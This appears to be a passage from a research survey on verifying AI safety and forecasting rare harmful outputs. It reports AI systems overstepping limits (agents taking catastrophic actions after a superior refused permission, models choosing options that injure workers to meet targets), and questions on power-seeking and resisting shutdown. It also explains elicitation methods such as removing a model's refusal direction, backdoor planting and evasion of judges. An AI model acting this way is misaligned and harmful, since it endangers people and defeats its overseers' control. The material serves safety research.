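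Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a general AI cannot be verifiably safe over time, which is stronger than his theorems support. They show that no algorithm can judge every possible rewrite, but a developer could allow only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. He regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifices may be large, but computability theory cannot settle whether the restricted system would still be general enough to be useful.

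### Verifying a neural network

Even where a check is possible in principle, it may take too long. Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If an engineer knows which units receive positive numbers, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But n units can have up to 2^n combinations of positive and negative inputs, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

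Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard even with one layer, and an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a step missing from an earlier argument for NP-completeness.

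Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified real networks, working with 45 prototypes for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Their program searches for an input that would violate a desired property. It starts with provisional values that may break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only where the repairs don't work. Many units never need splitting, so the search covers far fewer than 2^300 cases. The program proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework of this type for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

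NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a trained network may be much easier. The aircraft networks were manageable partly because of their size and partly because of the property to be proved. "Far enough away" and "clear of conflict" are both conditions on a few numbers, but nobody can write "the reply helps a poisoner" as an inequality.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) contains the closest theoretical counterpart to a search for harmful contexts. It studies whether a given encoder, which here is a transformer that reads a text and accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. This is the same kind of question as whether any context sets off a given behaviour. No general method can answer it when texts can be any length and numerical precision is unlimited, or even when precision grows slowly with text length. A method does exist for every class of encoder if text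 length is limited, and for the practically motivated encoders the paper considers if precision is fixed, but these methods can still require an enormous amount of computation.

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training has made a behaviour rare but not removed it, some contexts will still trigger it. The results above do not show that harmful contexts exist for a particular model.

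They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt serves as evidence about which source is speaking, and the model continues accordingly. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad source, each sentence multiplies the odds in that source's favour by about e^β, where β measures how well one sentence distinguishes the two. The odds start at about α, so they are even after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad source's worst-case score, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

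length = (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

For a weight of one in 100 million, with β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the required prompt length is about five sentences. Making the weight another thousand times smaller adds less than one and a half sentences. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the prompt increases the required length in proportion to the instruction's length. Sampling 100 replies and keeping the best adds less than a sentence. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text because the model's refusals are evidence for the good source.

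Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat. Since they couldn't extract a bad source from the model, they trained a copy to show an undesirable trait, such as a lack of agreeableness, and prompted the original model with the copy's sentences. The original behaved like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicted. Such traits are far less serious than mass violence, and the copy is only a stand-in for any bad source inside the original model.

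The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with "a finite probability", but the theorem also requires that the bad source stay bad after every prompt and that each further sentence keep distinguishing it from the good one. Dice, the hypothetical model whose failures don't depend on context, has no such source, so no prompt will raise its failure rate. The mixture describes real models better than Dice does, but nobody has shown that every rare behaviour of a real model comes from a persistent source.

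Where the assumptions hold and the prompt fits in the context window, the model on its own has no worst-case guarantee. This does not affect separate software that blocks tool calls. The theorem also identifies some of the dangerous contexts, namely those that resemble the bad source's writing, but it does not establish that there are no others.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone may also have planted a harmful condition deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm builds in a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the application.

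Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily verify. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the application contains a valid signature. However many applications the bank runs, it would have to forge a signature to find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some successful applications doesn't help the bank construct another. Similarly, if Password had an enormous number of passwords with no visible pattern, blocking each one after it was used would achieve almost nothing.

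An inspector who read the classifier's code might notice the part that verifies signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete network and its training data, because the firm trains the network honestly and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of network, one based on random features and one with a single hidden layer, but not for transformers. Both constructions depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.

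The bank could remove a backdoor's effect even if it can't find the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the firm used them. It could also add random noise to each application, which scrambles the signature if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are.

An attacker who can only supply training examples has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule by labelling which examples are triggers. If a model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't recover.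 But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't show how to get them. Finding harmful conditions that a model picked up by accident in training would also require examples.

### Computations with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram makes a broader claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that the only way to find the outcome of many processes is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. One of his examples, Rule 30, updates a row of black and white cells, choosing each cell's next colour based on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule takes one line to write down, yet nobody knows a formula that gives the colour of the middle cell after a billion steps.

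Complexity theorists have proved that some problems cannot be solved much faster than a certain rate, but nobody has shown that predicting a trained language model is one of them, so a shortcut may exist even though nobody has found one. Running a model for one reply takes little compute, so the absence of a shortcut would matter more for an agent that works for days. Each of the agent's steps depends on the results of earlier ones, and a test run would have to reproduce every web page and email the agent would encounter.

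Even an irreducible process can have predictable properties. We can know without running Rule 30 that every cell will be black or white. Likewise, an agent that works for days will not make a payment if the software around it has no access to a bank account.

### Impossible, probably infeasible, or only expensive

More computing power cannot remove the limits set by the theorems of Turing and Rice, but those limits apply to methods that must work for every program. The barriers to finding a planted backdoor, or to verifying every neural network quickly, depend on conjectures about which problems are hard. Few experts expect these conjectures to be false, but even if they are true, methods can still succeed on particular networks, as the aircraft example shows.

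No theorem rules out characterising the contexts that produce a harmful output, or giving a worst-case guarantee, for one fixed model with a limited context window and an exact definition of that output. There are far too many contexts to check one by one, but a proof can be much shorter than the list of cases it covers. For example, the proof that long multiplication gives the right answer is short because the method treats every column in the same way. We have to examine actual models to find out whether training leaves regularities of that kind in them, and whether those regularities bear on harm.

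A tester can forecast the rate of harmful outputs from a random sample of contexts. The forecast's accuracy depends on how many contexts the tester samples, and hardly at all on whether there are 10^9 or 10^5000 to sample from.

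## Forecasting how often harmful outputs will occur

The simplest way to forecast the rate of harmful outputs is to sample one output for each of these random contexts and count the harmful ones. With a well-trained model, a test of ordinary size often finds none, and the tester has to work out what a count of zero implies about the rate.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of a harmful output and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. It is about 3/n, because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and log 0.05 is close to −3. (All logarithms here are natural logarithms.)

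After 1,000 trials without a harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a harmful output, and a model that failed at that rate would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in a million uses. Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about a thousand times daily.

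*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends this reasoning to any number of failures and adds a lower bound. It splits the 5% chance of error between the two bounds, so its upper bound after n clean trials is slightly higher, about 3.7/n. If 10 of 10,000 sampled replies are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. If none are harmful, the lower bound is zero regardless of the number of trials.

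A bound on how often harmful outputs occur at one temperature doesn't carry over to a product that uses another. (Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens.) Using a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester generates 1,000 prompts from ten templates, and the model treats all prompts from one template alike, the test is closer to ten trials than to 1,000.

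### Risk across many queries

Counting failures loses information because each trial yields only a pass or a fail. A model may refuse two requests when a tester tries each once, even though it would answer one harmfully one time in 20 and the other one time in ten million. These requests differ in their elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output for a fixed context shows the harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each query in a test and use the results to forecast the model's behaviour over many more queries.

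One of their forecasts is of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Another is of the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is only 0.1%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has an elicitation probability of 50% and the other 999 have zero, both risks are 50%. An operator could eliminate the risk in the second case by blocking one query, but doing so in the first case would barely reduce the aggregate risk.

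### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The worst query among a million is likely to be worse than the worst among 1,000, and Jones and colleagues' method estimates by how much. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities:

| Elicitation probability | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 |
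| 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 10% | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| 44% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.25 |

The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts any score ψ back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the extrapolation can't produce a probability outside that range.

The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Pick out the ten highest scores in the test.
2. For each one, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher. For the highest of 1,000 scores it is about one in 1,000, for the next about two in 1,000, and so on.
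3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Follow the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds. This score, Q(n), is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

At Q(n) the share S is 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n. The line therefore gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues' paper has log n − b here, which appears to be a mistake because it doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

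As an invented example, suppose that the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1%, which is a score of −1.53, and that the fitted line passes through this point with a slope of −4. Then b is about −13.02. For a million queries, log n is 13.82, so Q(n) is (13.82 − 13.02)/4 = 0.20, which corresponds to a probability of 44% in the table. With the printed minus sign, the same formula would give the worst of the original 1,000 queries a probability of 99%, although its measured probability is 1%.

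A shortcut is to divide −log p by the fourth root of the factor by which n grows (in general, the root is the size of the slope). From 1,000 queries to a million, n grows by a factor of 1,000, whose fourth root is 5.62, so −log p falls from 4.61 to 0.82. The same method gives forecasts of 7.5% for 10,000 queries and 23% for 100,000.

The same line can forecast how common very risky queries are. In the invented example, the line reaches 50% when n is about 1.9 million, so roughly one query in two million would get a harmful answer at least half the time. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary ones from the test and extreme ones from the line, and put them into the product above.

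The forecast depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of −3 instead of −4, the forecast for a million queries would be 63%, and with −6 it would be 23%. Ten points don't determine the slope very precisely, and any error in the slope causes error in the forecasts.

### Why the points might lie on a line

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The largest of many independent draws follows, under fairly general conditions and after rescaling, one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the share of values above x is

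S = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

and μ and β are constants. Far out in the tail ε is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. So log S is close to −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theory does not imply that a language model's scores are of the Gumbel type, or that 1,000 queries reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training, in which a model's loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, but the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

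### Forecasts for 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had not been trained to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. The researchers divided these into small test sets and larger sets of up to 90,000 queries that stood in for deployment. They made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

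Of the forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries made using a sample of 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes tested, 72% were. The comparison method was a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and calculates how high the largest of n scores should be.

| Misuse forecasts | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
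| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Share of forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |

The log-normal fit does worse because its curve depends mostly on typical queries, which contain little information about the riskiest ones. It also tends to underestimate risk, which is the more dangerous error because it leads a developer to release a model believing it safer than it is. An overestimate may delay a release unnecessarily.

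An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but many of the true probabilities were so small that an error of this size would not change anyone's decision. They were small partly because the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence containing the information. A computer can calculate that probability in a single pass, but a model can reveal the same information in countless other sentences.

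A smaller experiment came closer to measuring how often harmful outputs occur. It sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the replies that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, a query in the larger set reached an elicitation probability of 50% but none in the test set did. The forecast was also above 50% in three quarters of these cases. This is the strongest evidence for the method's practical use, since checking the test set for queries above 50% would have found none. However, the larger sets had no more than 10,000 queries.

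The method also did well on milder forms of dangerous behavior. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 107 multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. They put the questions to the same model under about 100,000 different sets of developer's instructions, such as to act as a patient medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability of the bad answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. There the errors were 14 and 18 points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between options A and B may not match what it does when it writes freely.

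In these experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, because the researchers had to measure the true value to check the forecast. They expect forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation. The extra distance is small on a logarithmic chart, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### When the riskiest queries are of another kind

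Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

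They attribute the errors to three sources. Chance in the ten highest scores usually pushes the forecast up. If the true tail curves, the error can go either way. If deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set happens to lack, the forecast comes out too low, because the line describes only the other kinds. Chance in the highest scores may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Their queries for each topic all came from one model following one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of users.

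Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that tends to comply with a forbidden request on only one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts will most likely miss every prompt of this kind, but about a hundred of them will turn up in ten billion uses. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on these rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the rare scores. The extreme case is Password, the hypothetical model that fails only on one phrase, because its ten highest scores in a test without the phrase are no different from those of a model that never fails.

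Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, fit the line to the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the line's errors on the deployment set. They tried this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose instructions contained a secret word it was not to reveal. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the word, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the stronger ones. On secret words the model had not seen in training, the method cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. It also greatly reduced the highest probability of a leak.

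Training a model to be easier to forecast requires a safeguard, because a model can also become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly worse. When the researchers ran the training without one, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A gentler version of the training, which barely changed the model, improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. This work is at an early stage, and the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The training can also only make a kind of failure easier to forecast if that failure occurs on some of the training prompts.

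### Rare replies to a single prompt

All these forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a small one by plain sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues' experiment with 313 harmful requests shows why this is worth the effort. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when sampled once per request, each answering 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When sampled 10,000 times per request, they gave at least one harmful reply to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively.

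They reduced the cost with importance sampling. The idea is to sample from an altered model that produces harmful replies often, and then correct for the alteration. To build the altered model, they recorded the original's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, took the average difference, and partly removed this "refusal direction" while the model was writing. If q(x | c) is the probability that the altered model gives reply x in context c, and P(x | c) is the original's, then the estimate from k samples is

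p ≈ (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) P(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives harmful replies once in 10,000 times and the altered model half the time, and that each harmful reply is 5,000 times less probable under the original. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000. Plain sampling with 500 replies would most likely have found nothing.

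In practice, the ratios vary widely from reply to reply. If the altered model rarely writes the particular harmful replies that the original would write, a few samples with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the altered model close to the original, for example by using it only for the first part of each reply and the original for the rest. Their estimates then matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

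The researchers could compare the two methods only on requests for which plain sampling had found at least one harmful reply in 10,000, so this agreement covers only part of the range. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, and no count of real failures supports those. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers have and most outside testers lack. Schwarzer and Niekum also worry that deliberately inducing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This hardly matters when the failures are offensive text in a laboratory, but it would matter if an altered agent had working tools.

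In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri report a further reduction in the number of rollouts, or sampled replies, needed. They also start from a model and a copy without its refusal direction, but they blend the two by averaging their raw scores for every possible next token, with a varying weight α on the original. Harmful compliance is common when α is low and rare when it is near 1. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, the line would give a rate of one in 10,000 for the original.

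They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. They measured how well the new method could tell which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This only tests ranking, and a method can rank requests correctly while getting every rate wrong by the same factor. The new method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the copy without a refusal direction and left out the adjustments that Angell and colleagues had made to keep the altered model close to the original.

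Both methods are designed to find failures that become common once the tendency to refuse is gone, so they suit a model that can do something harmful but usually refuses. A failure with a different cause, such as Password's reaction to its phrase, might be as rare in the altered model as in the original.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a chain of small random changes to a text to search for unusual outputs of the original model, not an altered one. So far the method has been demonstrated on the readability of a small model's stories, not on harm. Other researchers try to use a model's internal activations to estimate how often rare outputs occur, with little or no sampling.

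Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower bound, rather than an estimate, on the probability that a prompt elicits a harmful reply. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. If the text at some point is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The probability of a harmful reply is therefore at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful branches that the search finds. The program uses the model's internal activity to guess where to search, and the bound remains valid, though lower, if the guess is bad. If the search finds a harmful opening with a probability of one in ten million, the tester knows the risk is at least that high, even though a million ordinary samples would probably include no harmful replies.

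A lower bound on the probability of a harmful output can prove that a model is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues still rely on sampling to get an upper bound for the same prompt, and 1,000 samples with no harmful output only lower that bound to 0.37%.

### The same request in other words

A precise estimate of how likely one prompt is to elicit a harmful reply is a poor guide to how likely a paraphrase is to do so. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases weren't designed to trick the model under test, but their estimated probabilities often differed from the original request's by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording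 and 28% with one paraphrase.

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect, because the highest estimate is partly due to chance. To check this, the researchers took 100 of the requests, drew 100 new replies to each, and counted the requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
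| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect of wording is therefore real, although it may be smaller than it appears in the most dramatic pairs. A tester who samples a single wording 10,000 times has measured the rate of harmful replies for that wording only, and the rate can be very different for others. The tester would learn more about what users will get from the same number of replies by sampling 100 for each of 100 wordings.

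The unevenness rules out confident predictions about a single new wording, but it doesn't prevent forecasts about many. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and the remaining 70% in a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one query in 500 exceeds 50%, for instance, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. These forecasts matched the deployment set well, but this was a fairly easy check. The random split put paraphrases of almost every request in both sets, so the deployment queries covered the same subjects in new wording. The formula gives a zero chance of any query worse than the worst one in the test, so forecasting beyond that point requires something like Jones and colleagues' line.

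### Certifying a conversation

Most of this work treats a single query and reply as the whole interaction, but people usually talk to a chatbot over many turns. If a model is at least 99% likely to stay safe in each turn, whatever came before, it is at least 0.99^k likely to stay safe for k turns, which is 82% for 20 turns and 37% for 100. This bound doesn't require the turns to be independent, but the 99% must hold at every point the conversation can reach, including those a patient attacker would steer it to.

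*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this simple product. It groups conversation states into modes, which are clusters in the numerical representation of the text. For each mode, it calculates a worst-case probability that the conversation stays safe and stays in that mode, and it does the same for moves between modes. Combining these probabilities gives a guaranteed level of safety about twice that of the simple product. The guarantee can't double in short conversations, where the product is already above one half, and doubling doesn't help much in very long ones. After 300 turns that are each 99% safe, it raises the guarantee from 5% to 10%. In experiments on six models, actual safety exceeded the guarantee, so the guarantee held but was pessimistic.

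A tester can avoid the multiplication by treating each whole conversation as one trial. If 1,000 simulated conversations contain no harmful output, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of conversations from the same source will contain one. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying software built on language models, includes specifications of this kind, in which a conversation follows a random walk through a graph of possible turns or adapts to the model's replies, and reports Clopper–Pearson intervals for the result. *Lumos* argues that testers should write such specifications in a dedicated language. When Claude was asked to write the same certifications as ordinary Python programs, it included unnecessary and possibly wrong statistics.

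The certificate then covers conversations with the simulated user. Real users may be more persistent or inventive, or may ask about other things. Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling could extend to conversations by multiplying the correction ratios of all the turns. This also needs a simulated user, and they have not tried it. They also did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering, which are now common.

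### Fallible judges and changing users

A count of failures also depends on how outputs are judged. Angell and colleagues used other language models as judges, and for the 313 harmful requests the judge was a small model trained for the task. A judge that flags harmless replies inflates the estimated failure rate, while one that misses harmful replies weakens the evidence from a test that finds no failures. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no flagged outputs is about 3/(sn). After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.6% if the judge catches half of the harmful outputs and 3% if it catches a tenth. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that evade the judge, in which case s would be lowest for the outputs that matter most.

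The models in these experiments are small or old by current standards. Angell and colleagues used open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and the Claude models in Jones and colleagues' study date from 2024. The formulas also apply to newer models, but the measured rates don't, and whether the straight lines hold must be checked for each model. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

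Every forecast here also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Suppose a model fails on half of all skilled attacks and on nothing else. If one query in 10,000 is a skilled attack, the failure rate is 0.005%. If a working attack spreads on social media and the share rises to one in 100, the rate becomes 0.5%.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a tester can't rule out this problem by showing that the two sources of queries are similar overall. However close the sources are by standard statistical measures, their worst-case scores can differ by any amount once the number of queries is large enough. A type of query that appears once in a billion hardly affects the overall comparison, but it can entirely determine the worst case. In their experiment with the secret word, taking the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the forecasts'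 squared error from about 3 to 14.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep forecasting after release, using users' actual queries. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model had come to a given failure, and the forecast would indicate how much longer it could run at low risk. This approach accounts for gradual changes in use but gives no warning of an attack that works well the first time anyone tries it.

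## When models have endorsed or taken extreme actions

Developers can learn little about extreme actions from forecasts built on users' ordinary queries, because an ordinary chatbot rarely gets the chance to take such actions. Researchers therefore invent scenarios in which a model could launch a missile, blackmail a manager or injure workers, and count how often it does. In some of these experiments, a model took the worst available action almost every time. How well these results predict a model's behavior in everyday use depends on what the experiment measured.

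### Stated, chosen and enacted behaviour

Stated behaviour is an opinion a model gives in conversation, for example that a massacre would be justified. Chosen behaviour is an option the model selects from a list someone else has written, usually by answering with a single letter. Enacted behaviour is a command the model issues in a real or simulated environment that responds to the command.

The same model can respond differently to a direct question, a forced choice and a simulation because it computes new probabilities from each context. If someone asks whether blackmail is wrong, the context resembles an ethics lesson, and a model trained to be a decent assistant will almost certainly answer yes. A forced choice adds a goal and a consequence for missing it, and rules out other responses, such as a question to a colleague or a third plan. A simulation restores some of that freedom, and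 the model's earlier actions and their results become part of the context.

A model's opinions are weak evidence of what it will choose, and its choices are weak evidence of how it will act. Its actions in simulations are also weak evidence of its actions in real settings, because few workplaces are as dramatic as the simulated ones.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

The best-known case of a model publicly endorsing something extreme came in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, not the underlying model. For about 16 hours, the instructions had told Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. As a result, Grok often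 gave extremist replies to extremist posts. After Grok's posts appeared, xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions.

This is a good explanation because anyone with access to the system can test it by removing the lines. But each line looks like ordinary advice on style, and xAI did not foresee their combined effect. The explanation also covers only one model with one set of instructions, and another developer couldn't use it to predict which other harmless-looking instructions would have a similar effect.

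### Rating harm and choosing it

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) compares models' opinions about harm with their choices. In each scenario, the model is a manager with a target to meet. In one, it runs a farm and must increase crop yield. Option A meets the target but causes minor injuries among the workers, while option B avoids the injuries but misses the target. The researchers add pressure by telling the model that the harm is small and hard to trace, that competitors already accept it, or that the company may replace a model that fails.

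The researchers gave six models 1,428 of these dilemmas. They also asked the models to rate which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 1 means the option that meets the target is much more harmful and 4 means the two options are equally harmful. People gave an average rating of 2.14.

| Model | Harm rating | Chose the harmless option | Same, with an instruction that only the goal matters |
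|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.07 | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.52 | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 1.83 | 87% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 90% |

Every model recognised the harmful option, but recognising it did not predict whether the model would avoid it. Asking only for the models' opinions would have ranked two of them in the wrong order, because Qwen-3-8B rated the harm as most serious and avoided it least, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as least serious and avoided it most.

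The last column shows the effect of adding two sentences: "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters." Gemini went from choosing the harmless option more than half the time to almost never choosing it. All the models became more careful when the harm affected 15% of people instead of 5%. When the benefit to the company rose from 10% to 50%, GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose harm more often, but GPT-5 and Claude hardly changed.

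Claude's high score may come from avoiding whichever option the text described as damaging, rather than from carefully weighing injuries to people. In 1,012 further scenarios where the only harm was to cheap, replaceable property such as furniture, Claude accepted the damage just 13% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. Avoiding the damaging option works when it is clearly labelled, but it's less useful when every option does some harm or when nobody has spelled the harm out. The multiple-choice questions that Jones and colleagues used to forecast power-seeking have the same limitation.

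### Agents whose harmless actions keep failing

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) let models act as agents over many rounds in four scenarios. In one, the agent has to defend a country against invasion, and in another it has to make the country dominant through war. The other two are set in a laboratory, where the agent has to either stop a pandemic or win scientific awards. The agent can take 13 actions, such as sending messages or analysing tactics. Exactly one of them is catastrophic, for example a nuclear strike.

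A second model describes what happens after each action. The researchers set it to report a bad outcome three times out of four, so the agent's task keeps going wrong. The agent can ask a superior for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the superior always refuses. A run ends when the agent takes that action anyway or after 30 rounds.

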